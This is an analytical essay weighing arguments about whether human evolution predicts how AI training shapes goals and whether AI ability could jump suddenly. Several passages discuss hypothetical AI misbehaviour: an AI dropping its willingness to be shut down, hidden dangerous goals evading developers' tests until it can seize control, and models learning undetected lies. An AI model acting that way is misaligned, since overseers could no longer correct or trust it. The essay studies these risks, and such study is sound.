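Sotala rejects the premise that selection optimized humans for fitness. On Sotala's account, selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. One of Sotala's examples is a breeder who likes pale moths and owns a hundred of various shades. Their colour depends on a gene with a pale and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. In this population, 36 moths have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths reproduce, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. If each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene, the results are

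pale: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400 copies, so fitness = 5,400/120 = 45

dark: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600 copies, so fitness = 2,600/80 = 32.5

These figures show how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. It would be strange to say the breeder was selecting for fitness, and the arithmetic is the same if birds take the breeder's place. In England's industrial cities, soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths outnumbered them again.

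Sotala draws an optimistic conclusion from this. Although selection kept changing its target, one trait it favoured was caring about one's children, and people still do. AI developers can keep their target fixed, so an AI might retain its intended goal even more reliably.

In a reply published beneath the essay, another contributor accepted most of the biology but kept the analogy. The breeder picks a colour and decides which moths reproduce, so their fitness depends on the breeder's taste. In nature, a colour spreads because moths that have it survive and reproduce more in their surroundings, which is how pale and dark wings each spread in England. The contributor also pointed out that the argument doesn't require humans to have acquired any new drives. Selection favoured certain drives because they led to surviving offspring in ancestral conditions. People still have those drives, but they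 now live in conditions where the drives have different consequences.

The reply seems right, and the premise needs only a small change, to say that selection spread whatever drives raised fitness under the conditions at the time. This change weakens the argument somewhat. If selection worked only through such drives, it is less surprising that people don't have fitness as a goal, so the human case is weaker evidence about AI.

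Sotala then distinguished a weak claim from a strong one. He accepted the weak claim, that if an AI learns to pursue a goal in one context, we have no particular reason to expect it to keep pursuing that goal in a very different context. He rejected the strong claim, that human history gives us good reason to expect the AI to depart so far from the goal that its behaviour becomes unrecognizable. The other contributor replied that the weak claim was the whole argument and was sufficient.

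They also disagreed about how much it matters that the drives are old. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, and then people eradicated smallpox. Fear of death and concern for others were ancient, but they led to new actions once people knew enough. An AI's drives could likewise stay the same while its actions changed drastically. Sotala answered that people from the distant past would understand the campaign against smallpox and might well cheer. That is probably true, but those people had human drives too. In the analogy, humans correspond to the AI and the developers to natural selection, which can't approve or disapprove of anything.

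### Children, sperm banks and birth rates

The premise that humans do not aim at fitness is easy to defend if it means only that fitness isn't their overriding goal. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) imagines an offer to kill a person and use their atoms to build something that would spread their genes as effectively as possible. A creature that cared only about fitness would find this about the best offer possible, but most people would find it abhorrent.

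Wanting children is much closer to fitness, though, and most people do want children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22 percent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. Sotala also doubts that contraception broke an ancient link between sex and offspring, because people have always limited their families by killing or neglecting infants. Anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, and 54 of them ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children can work, have larger families than foragers, for whom young children are a burden. Sotala infers that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that they still use it. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning modern societies to the habits of foragers.

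This explains well why people have few children, but it doesn't show that having few children still serves fitness. Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. A forager who gave up a newborn might have saved an older child, whereas couples in rich countries who stop at one child rarely do so because a second would starve. The same way of weighing children against other things can therefore leave people with fewer descendants, even though it once helped them have more.

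Birth rates are consistent with this argument. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows births per woman falling in every world region between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialized regions, they fell from roughly three or four to two or fewer.

Sperm donation is even harder to reconcile with the view that people pursue fitness. A donor can have many children whom other people feed and bring up, and some serial donors have had hundreds. A man who cared above all about spreading his genes would pay to donate, but sperm banks have to pay their donors. Practical obstacles explain part of this, because the banks reject most applicants and require donors to abstain from sex before donating, but most men have never looked into donating.

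*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who considers human evolution an alignment success, and the pseudonymous TekhneMakre. Cannell points out that some men go to great lengths to donate sperm, and that a few have committed serious crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre accepts that some of these men maximize fitness, or nearly do, but stresses that they are rare.

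Few men are drawn to sperm banks, surely because there were none in the ancestral environment and so selection never favoured donation. One could raise this as an objection, but it supports the argument. When sperm banks appeared, people followed their old drives, although they could easily have worked out that donating would increase their fitness.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a weaker example in the supplement, an imagined treatment that replaces a child's DNA with different molecules and protects the child from all illness. They expect that most parents would eventually welcome it, and conclude that people don't care about their genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique written after the book, objects that selection favours inherited traits and not particular molecules. If the number of molecules mattered, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of DNA, which take very little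 energy to make. Human red blood cells instead get rid of their nucleus and the DNA in it. Parents who accepted the treatment might still want descendants who resembled them, so the example proves little. The objection does not apply to the examples of contraception and sperm donation.

### Counting people instead of motives

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) measures evolution's success by the number of copies of a species' genes. By this measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. People have reshaped the world for about 10,000 years in pursuit of what their brains want, and the human population has soared. Cannell argues that any difference between what brains want and what selection favours must therefore have done little harm to human reproduction so far. People without children don't count against this, according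 to Cannell, because many members of any species fail to reproduce.

TekhneMakre replied that selection does not favour genes for increasing a species' numbers. It favours genes that become more common than their rivals, which can have the opposite effect. Sotala describes an example from a biology textbook. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water and nutrients, so trees replace bushes. But trees spend energy on their trunks and shade one another, so a wood full of trees produces less fruit. To put invented numbers on this, let *p* be the proportion of plants that are trees, and suppose that

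offspring per bush = 2 − 1.5*p*

offspring per tree = 2.2 − 1.5*p*

A tree always leaves 0.2 more offspring than a bush, so trees take over. But when every plant is a tree, each leaves only 0.7 offspring and the population shrinks. One therefore can't tell from population size alone whether the members of a species are doing what selection favours. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

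Cannell and TekhneMakre can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Suppose that every option open to a person has a score for how much the person wants it and another for how much it adds to fitness. Let both scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The highest of ten scores on such a curve averages 1.54, and the highest of a thousand averages 3.24. A person who picks the most wanted option then gets, on average, a fitness score of

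0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23 with ten options

0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59 with a thousand options

Fitness more than doubles as the number of options grows, which is Cannell's point. But choosing for fitness would have yielded 1.54 and then 3.24, so the shortfall also doubles, from 0.31 to 0.65, which is TekhneMakre's point. The calculation assumes that the correlation holds even for extreme options, and sucralose shows that it may not.

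They also disagree about whether the success will last. TekhneMakre argues that human numbers grew as a side effect of technology, which gives people power for almost any purpose. With still more power, people would pursue their own ends, and some already hope to abandon DNA. Cannell considers this circular because it treats a predicted failure as evidence that failure is likely. TekhneMakre replies that what people say and feel today is already evidence about what they want. That seems right, though an actual collapse in human numbers would be stronger evidence.

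Selection might also reverse the fall in birth rates. Commenters on Cannell's essay noted that women worldwide still had about 2.3 children on average, slightly more than the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and that groups with large families would inherit the world. Suppose that 99 percent of people have 1.5 children per couple and 1 percent have 4. The large group shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per generation while the small one doubles. After five generations, the ratio of the small group to the large one is

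(1/99) × (2/0.75)⁵ ≈ 1.36

and the small group has become the majority. This works only if children keep their parents' habits. Another commenter replied that culture changes faster than genes and that no community has proved immune to falling birth rates.

Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we might find the ruins of intelligent dinosaurs that had died out, and we have found none. But we know of no other species that came close to building a city, so the lack of ruins is very weak evidence about what happens to species that do.

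Cannell's optimism about AI depends on there being many systems. A large population can serve a purpose that most of its members ignore, because their individual errors partly cancel out. Cannell concedes that the comparison no longer holds, and disaster becomes more likely, if the first AI to pass some threshold suddenly takes over the world.

### How much overlap would be enough

Soares thinks an AI that cared about humans only as much as people care about their children would not be good enough, even though people care about their children a good deal. He separates two claims that critics often run together. The first, which should be uncontroversial, is that humans trade fitness off against other things. The second, which is much more controversial, is that an AI that valued goodness only as humans value fitness would produce a poor future. Soares defends both, arguing that small mismatches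 grow when a powerful mind pursues its goals to the limit, and that such an AI would find its own equivalents of contraception. A passage in *The Standard Analogy* goes further, claiming that whatever an optimizer doesn't explicitly value will disappear as the optimizer grows more powerful.

Human history only partly supports the claim about a poor future. The link between parental love and fitness has weakened, but there are still billions of people. Soares also relies on the idea that human values are far more complex and fragile than fitness, so that a future missing a few of them could be worth very little. That may be true, but evolution provides no evidence for this claim about human values. Some people hope that an AI would learn honesty and cooperation, as humans did, if those around it had to be able to trust it. Soares calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another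 occasion.

The argument survives as the claim that a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce a mind that plans for another. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that this is possible. Humans are a real example, though TekhneMakre came to think that "misaligned" was the wrong word for the mismatch, because evolution isn't an agent with goals, and proposed "selection-misalignment" instead.

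Human history is a single case, so it does not establish that a *large* gap is likely. Even in that case, the size of the gap depends on whether one measures it by population growth or by the children that potential sperm donors never had. Forecasting a similar gap in AI also assumes that its cause will recur. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, humans acquired stand-ins for fitness because their ancestors needed working drives long before they could understand what the drives were for. A language model has already read a great deal about human values by the time its developers train it to act on them, so it may not need such stand-ins.

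## How far AI training resembles natural selection

Human history supports a forecast about AI only if AI training shares whatever features of natural selection made people want things other than offspring. The two processes share some mathematics but also differ in ways that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, as do their critics. The two sides disagree about whether those differences make unintended goals less likely.

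### Two ways of climbing a slope

With Δ for "change in", the gradient descent step for a single weight, with learning rate η, is

Δ*w* = η × (∂*S*/∂*w*)

Biologists have used a similar equation since the 1970s. Lande's equation describes how the average traits of a population change from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = *G* ∇ ln *W̄*

Here *z̄* is the list of average traits, such as beak depth and length in a population of birds, and *W̄* is the population's average fitness. ∇ ln *W̄* contains one slope for each trait, which is the proportional increase in average fitness per unit increase in that trait. *G* measures how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together.

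Suppose beak depth has a heritable variance of 0.5 mm², and fitness rises by 20 percent per millimetre of depth. The average beak then deepens by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 mm in a generation. If the birds had no genetic differences, *G* would be zero and beaks would stay the same, however useful a deeper one might be. Now suppose the genes for deep beaks also tend to make beaks long, with a covariance of 0.3 mm². Beaks then also lengthen by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 mm, even though length does not affect survival.

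Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent", with *G* in the role of the learning rate. Grimmer also derives stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of data, from a model of an evolving population. The derivation needs organisms that reproduce asexually and have genes that vary continuously, as weights do. It also needs a particular amount of random drift. For a single trait, the variance of the drift has to equal, approximately,

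μ² − (*V*ₙₑₓₜ − *V*ₙₒᵥᵥ)

where μ is the typical size of a mutation and *V* is the variance of the group whose average the equation tracks. Ordinary training lacks this noise, so an engineer would have to add it before the training counted as a simulation of evolution. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, also needs a change to its momentum term, which carries part of each step over into the next.

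Several of these assumptions fail for real organisms. DNA comes in separate letters, sex shuffles genes, and populations split into species. The slope also changes as organisms alter one another's surroundings, as when trees shade their neighbours. Selection happens because some variants leave more offspring than others, without any calculation of a slope, and the population's average follows the slope only if the variants differ by small steps. Computers can calculate the slope for every weight directly, which Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, describes as a vastly more efficient way to get the same update.

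The likeness is real, but many other things share it. Frank (2025) fits natural selection and stochastic gradient descent into one law,

Δθ = *M f* + *b* + ξ

in which *f* is the slope, *M* rescales the step, *b* adds effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. The same law covers Newton's method, a way of solving equations that long predates computers. Nobody expects Newton's method to produce a mind with unwanted desires, so the shared form can't be enough to predict them.

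The equations imply that if two motives produce the same behaviour throughout training, they earn the same score, so neither gradient descent nor natural selection favours one over the other. How often this leaves an AI with the wrong motive depends on factors the equations omit.

### The genome and the weights

Selection changes brains by changing genes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four letters and so holds two bits:

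3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Much of the human genome is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

The two processes also take in information at very different rates. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection could add only a handful of bits to the human genome per generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, computes a slope for every weight from each batch of text. The number of weights may exaggerate this difference. One of Buckman's readers suggested that models have so many weights mainly because large, dense grids of numbers suit the hardware, and that a much smaller network does the useful computation.

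The genome guides the growth of a brain that then learns from experience, so natural selection could influence what people want only by biasing that growth and learning. Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that this indirectness makes evolution a poor analogy for AI training, because developers train the whole system directly. He also uses the indirectness in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* to explain why human culture took off so suddenly.

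Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can change a model's weights directly. When they see a bad answer, gradient descent can adjust every weight that contributed to it, whereas natural selection depended on a helpful mutation arising by chance. But developers don't know which weight settings correspond to the goal they intend, so the adjustments still depend on how the model behaves and how that behaviour is scored.

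Yudkowsky and Soares add that selection had its own advantage, since it could try out different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent only fills in a design that engineers have fixed. Llama's 126 layers allow at most about 500 calculations in sequence for each word or part of a word it produces. From this they guessed that the models of 2024 were enormous collections of shallow patterns. By August 2025 they found the shallowness harder to see, and models that reason in writing can carry out far more than 500 steps in sequence. So the guess is a poor reason to think that later models lack lasting goals.

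### What developers can do that selection could not

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that the evolution comparison is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Nothing in evolution was trying to make creatures that would still pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, but developers will try to do the equivalent with AI. MacAskill did accept the comparison as a way to give a layperson the gist of AI training, and as a reminder that training doesn't automatically produce the intended goal in new conditions.

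Developers also have better tools for shaping a mind than evolution had. MacAskill pointed out that they can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including some designed to make it misbehave. They can shape a single mind in detail as training proceeds, and they can partly see inside it. They can also train against a desire for power or self-replication, which evolution strongly favored.

A simple calculation shows what inspection and retraining could be worth. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a model with a dangerous goal. A test catches nine out of ten of these models and never rejects a good one. If the developers discard every model that fails and start again until one passes, the chance that the passing model is dangerous is

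(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 percent

instead of 10 percent. Selection had no such procedure. But the benefit depends on the test, and on the runs failing independently. If the dangerous goal shows only when an AI is really able to seize control, the test may catch none of the bad models, and the figure stays at 10 percent. Developers can't easily stage that situation. A person who was told in a laboratory that they now ruled the galaxy wouldn't believe it, and a capable AI might not either.

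Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but considers them very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. Evolution, on this account, only illustrates that the link between what a mind is trained for and what it ends up pursuing is complicated. Bensinger also gives the argument without evolution:

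1. Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives, which balance out at success in training.
2. Today's models show many signs of such a mixture, some of it very strange.
3. Developers' repairs tend to hide a problem and leave its causes in place. A model that researchers have painstakingly corrected may misbehave again as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

This version is better than the analogy because researchers can check its second and third steps on real models, as later experiments do. But it looks less persuasive than the original argument, because the long history of human evolution no longer counts as extra evidence.

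Max Harms, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes more in *Max Harms's Shortform*, agreeing that the comparison has limited value and accepting MacAskill's point that evolution wasn't trying. Harms thinks pessimists and optimists differ largely in how incompetent they expect people to be. That seems right about much of this dispute, since a tool for inspecting models makes no difference if a company in a hurry ignores the results.

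Bensinger had said that present alignment work is relevant to a superintelligence but insufficient for it. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of this, given that future researchers may have more time and the help of AI systems close to human ability. MacAskill has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 10 percent, which is still a serious risk. The differences between AI training and evolution are good reasons not to treat unintended goals as nearly certain, but they don't show that developers will remove such goals in time.

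### Learning about the goal before pursuing it

Early humans had no concept of fitness, so selection had to work through drives such as hunger and affection. Language models, by contrast, learn from human text, and current ones can define inclusive fitness well or list what people would want from an ideal companion. Developers who reward helpful behaviour may therefore need only to connect the model's actions to an idea of helpfulness it already has. Something like this seems to happen when developers train a model to support people in distress. The model recognizes that a user's belief is irrational and gently questions it. Sometimes it encourages the delusion instead, which suggests that training also taught it to please users.

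Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can understand a motive without having it. It can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and what friends will say without being friendly. They compare a language model to a person who is shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between aliens and whose only task is to guess what comes next. That person might come to understand the aliens very well without sharing any of their concerns.

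The reply is correct that a model can have a concept without being guided by it, since a base model can continue a villain's speech as readily as a saint's. But the original comparison is still weakened, because selection gave humans stand-ins for fitness partly for lack of a suitable concept. The remaining difficulty is making the right concept guide behaviour. Human text also supplies concepts nobody wants an AI to aim at, such as whatever a rater will approve of.

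### Three versions of the comparison

The differences have led people to match biology with AI in other ways.

| Version | In the place of natural selection | In the place of a lifetime | What it suggests about goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Gradient descent | One conversation or task | Stand-ins for the reward, which come apart from it in new conditions |
| AI research as evolution | Engineers who write the training code | All of training | Goals that depend on the reward and on what the AI experiences |
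| Training as breeding | Developers who choose the data and the reward | One conversation or task | Roughly the intended traits, with side effects nobody checked |

Buckman compares training to evolution because of how models learn, not because of any danger they pose. Training a broadly capable model takes far more text than any person ever reads, while people can learn from an explanation or a few examples. But a model can also pick up a skill from a few examples during a conversation. If that is the counterpart of human learning, training's need for more text is not a flaw in AI. Training a model on a new skill can also erase an old one, and one of Buckman's readers noted that our ancestors likewise "forgot" how to breathe under water. The one mismatch Buckman sees is that a model starts a conversation far more capable than a newborn. If the comparison also holds for goals, the weights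 contain the equivalent of inborn drives, which is the reading that best supports Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) compares engineers to evolution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn and reason about almost any subject. In Byrnes's analogy, the program that engineers write to train an AI corresponds to the human genome, the training to a person's lifetime of learning, and the trained model to the adult.

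Byrnes objected to a forecast of how AGI would arise, in which an automated search finds the AI's algorithm, the search does the real design work without people understanding it, and the finished AI no longer needs the search to think. Byrnes thought it unlikely that all three would hold. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from birds without breeding flying machines, and people had likewise invented every important learning algorithm themselves. Automated search suits programs that are complicated but take little computation to run, like one that labels photographs. Learning algorithms are simple in principle but take a lot of it, so Byrnes expected people to keep designing them by hand.

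Language models have since come closer to the pattern than this argument suggests. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent determines how a model does almost everything, and the finished model can carry out long tasks with its weights fixed. Both mappings are therefore partly right. The code resembles a genome in that people could print it out and read it, and the weights do in that they carry what the system brings to each new task.

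People who prefer the comparison with lifetime learning often do so because it seems more hopeful. Most children grow up to care about some of the people who raised them, so an AI with a well-chosen reward and upbringing might do the same. But children also learn to follow rules only when someone is watching, and an AI won't have a child's inborn reactions unless somebody works out how to build them in. Byrnes expected very difficult alignment problems whichever comparison held, and had no idea which case would be easier.

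The choice between these mappings depends partly on how much of what people want is learned, which is unresolved. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says that evolution mostly produced a learning algorithm and the rewards that guide it. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning a smaller role, and Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to them. If genes specify human desires fairly directly, selection looks more like a process that sets a mind's goals, but if people learn most of their desires, the closest counterpart to AI training is learning during childhood.

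### What dogs suggest

AI training seems closer to breeding than to natural selection in one respect, because developers pick the training text and decide what to reward, much as a breeder chooses an animal's surroundings and which traits to select. For example, people have spent some ten thousand years breeding dogs to live with them. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the main exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression.

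The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also considers breeding the better comparison. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, the humans they bred would probably have had both qualities across the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans then ran further breeding, the process might fail only at abilities very far beyond ours.

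Breeders still get traits they didn't select for. Breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing, much as the imaginary birds got longer beaks along with deeper ones. Selection can also miss a trait altogether. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to humans but hides it from deer, which can't easily tell orange from green. Similarly, an AI might have traits that developers' tests don't detect.

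The tiger example may make it seem more likely than it is that a model will learn the wrong motive. Developers can give a model billions of examples of what they want, and neural networks tend to settle on simple patterns that fit their training. A strange hidden motive that passed every test would often be more complicated than the intended one. Yet the simplest motive that fits the examples could still be wrong. If every door in training is red, for example, a model might learn to look for red things instead of doors. Training doesn't choose among motives at random, so the number of possible wrong motives isn't enough to show how likely a model is to learn one.

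Dogs are also poor evidence of how an AI would behave if it became very powerful, because no breeder has seen what a dog would do if it could redesign its owner. A superintelligent dog that loved people might replace them with companions who had endless time to play. Gradient descent has advantages over breeding, since it doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations and can work with concepts no dog has. But breeding succeeded with dogs while people remained in charge, and a superintelligence might end human control.

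### Why kindness may be harder to get

Yudkowsky and Soares use the differences between selection and gradient descent to argue that AI is less likely to acquire human-like kindness. Friendship and honesty arose among people who had to cooperate and compete in small groups. Most animals didn't acquire the human form of these traits. Lions, for example, routinely kill the cubs of rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that evolution would produce the same values if it started over from jellyfish, or that developers could produce them by training AIs in a simulated tribe. Biologists still don't know everything that caused these values to evolve, and even in a perfect simulation, gradient descent might find another solution.

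Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. The genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, but a few genes could make them real friends, which was a simple way to look like good ones. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate patterns, so it relies less on this kind of shortcut.

Suppose that a creature faces 1,000 kinds of situation, and that honesty works better in 990 of them and lying works better in the other 10. If its mind has room for only one rule, "be honest" scores 990 and "lie" scores 10, so selection favours honesty. A mind that also has room for ten exceptions can score 1,000 by lying in only those 10 cases, so on these assumptions greater capacity leads to a worse character.

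But this argument depends on how developers score the lies. If they detect and penalize all ten, honesty scores 1,000 and the exceptions lose points. The capacity that lets a model store exceptions to honesty also lets it learn something closer to what its developers want than a crude rule like "eat what tastes sweet". Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that human-like kindness won't appear by accident. Whether developers can train it in deliberately depends on how many score-raising lies they fail to detect, and on what the model learns from those lies.

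## Human history as evidence for a sudden jump in AI ability

People also use the comparison between training and natural selection to forecast how fast AI will improve. Our ancestors began making stone tools about 2.5 million years ago, and for most of the time since, their tools improved very slowly. Farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 6,000, which left little time for the brain to evolve much. Yet in that time humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. According to the sharp left turn argument, AI could make a similar leap in ability, and whatever had kept it well behaved might then stop working.

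### The leap and what it leaves behind

Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose skills carry over so well to new subjects that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology and can threaten the world more or less alone. It would not need practice at its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. As evidence that ability can jump suddenly, Soares points out that humans with machines far outdo every other animal in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry.

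To explain why alignment would lag behind, Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to leave Minecraft's landscape intact and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy, but then the AI becomes far more capable. Its methods of reasoning work just as well in new situations, but its willingness to be shut down disappears, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

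Soares thinks an AI could make this jump by redesigning itself but would not have to, since humans overtook the other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains. Soares also admits that the forecast is hard to test. Most of the evidence Soares expects to see in advance is already available, so people who doubt the forecast now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. A superintelligence that arrived without a sharp turn would refute the forecast, but knowing that would be of little use by then.

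### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Pope accepts that human abilities increased suddenly but argues that the cause has no counterpart in AI. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Selection slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation starts learning from nothing. Humans go through the same cycle, except that they pass on part of what they know before they die.

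Pope uses a rough calculation to show how much difference this could make. Suppose that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Selection makes one update in the same period. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, that still leaves

1.26 billion / 10,000 ≈ 126,000

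so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. The calculation counts one brain update as equal to one round of selection, and Pope thinks that it is probably worth more. The inputs are guesses, but they could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If culture preserved only one part in 10 million, it would still be more than a hundred times as fast as genes.

On this account, brains improved smoothly and could already learn quickly. Human abilities then grew rapidly once people no longer lost everything they had learned when they died.

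AI developers would have to deliberately recreate this situation by running billions of steps of learning inside each step of a slower outer search, then deleting the result and starting again. In practice, they put most of their computing power into one large training run. Researchers have tried a nested method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learning as on the outer search, but others then got about the same performance with almost no inner learning.

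Developers do train each new model from scratch, which may look like the same waste. Pope answers that each leading model uses many times more computation than the one before. Suppose that each uses ten times as much. All the earlier training runs together then amount to

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of the latest one, so even perfect reuse would add only about 11 percent. Nothing like a factor of 100,000 is waiting to be released.

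Pope compares the argument to a warning about exploding cars. Someone tells engineers that their cars will blow up once they become powerful enough, because those of an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. But insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its explosions. The example could even do harm by leading them to put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire. Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, human history gives us no further evidence about AI progress. We should then leave evolution out of our forecasts, even as an illustration.

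Pope treats the alignment half of the argument in a similar way. Because every brain learns afresh, he says, modern humans are a new training run on different data, not systems trained on the savannah and then released into cities. He concludes that they can't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. This is less convincing than his account of the leap, because people's inborn drives did come from the old surroundings, and the argument about sugar and contraception depends on those drives.

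### How well anyone understands the leap

Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what happened to our ancestors, and in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit (2023) doubts that anyone knows this. Many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys could already copy a great deal from their parents. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, it is strange that evolution took so long to build on this ability.

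Perhaps something else changed first and made learning from others more worthwhile. Kulveit's candidates include fire, which saves energy on digestion, as well as language and easier ways to cooperate. Culture may also have become a second process of evolution, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the useful ones survived. It is hard to choose between these explanations by looking at people today, because thousands of generations of life with culture have since changed human biology. Similarly, the fact that chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves doesn't show that hidden harmlessness in their ancestors produced the first chihuahua.

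What we should expect from AI depends partly on which of these stories is true. Kulveit imagines a 128-bit magic spell that gives a 50 percent fitness advantage to anyone who can repeat it exactly. Long before anyone found the spell, our ancestors could have passed on that much information. Their abilities would then have jumped because somebody stumbled on the right bits, not because they could pass on more. If the human leap happened that way, an AI might also stumble on something that makes its abilities jump, however efficiently its developers train it.

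Jacob Cannell replied that the other channels in animals can't carry general knowledge about the world. He argued that a species takes off once it passes on more new information than it loses through deaths, and that this required symbolic language. Kulveit answered that language supports the rival explanation, because it may have been a sudden improvement in the use of existing capacity. He compared it to the modem, which let telephone wires carry far more than voices without anyone laying new cable.

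The timing is also hard to explain. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, and one reader of Kulveit's essay argued that for most of the time since then our species had only a moderate advantage over its relatives. Farming then began independently in about six places. A reader of Pope's essay asked why this second leap happened so long after people could pass on what they learned. Knowledge may have taken a long time to build up, which would fit Pope's account, but the dates don't rule out the other explanations.

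Kulveit's reply weakens Pope's dismissal of the original forecast but doesn't restore the forecast, because Kulveit shares Pope's distrust of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution. Kulveit also questions whether AI is free of the bottleneck. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and then opened a new conversation, the model retained nothing of the idea. In this respect it resembled an animal whose learning dies with it, although developers can train a later model on records of conversations.

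Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to Pope's standard of evidence. He argued that if we had to ignore every historical case whose cause we understood and could not find in the new situation, we would have to throw out most arguments from history. He imagined a past in which civilization took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. In his view, that past would surely make us expect smoother progress and better alignment from AI, so the actual past must be at least weak evidence against both.

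Mowshowitz is right unless we are certain what caused the human leap and that AI lacks that cause, and Kulveit gives good reasons not to be certain. Human history is therefore weak evidence for a sudden leap in AI ability, though Pope says it is no evidence at all. It is too weak to justify Soares's confidence. Pope's account of the human case also suggests that an AI would need a billion-to-one advantage over the process that trains it, but Mowshowitz asked why it would need so much when a far smaller advantage could be enough to escape control.

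### A better story than evolution

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed forecasts, but still expects a sharp left turn. Byrnes had earlier compared the genome to engineers' code, and turns this comparison into a story about Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago to leave many descendants. Ev gave them a brain that learns, a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar, tested them in Africa and left. Ev returns in 2025 to find them exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen and taking drugs to suppress their appetite and fertility. Ev had planned their drives in detail but could not foresee what they would want once they had invented so many new options. Byrnes thinks AI programmers may be similarly surprised.

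People managed all this with much the same brains throughout. Byrnes attributes it to their combined ability to come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them. Pope focuses mainly on how ideas pass from one person to another. But a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics without being given new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, also improved without human help, but the rules of the game determined who had won. In law, business and philosophy, no comparable rules determine which ideas are good.

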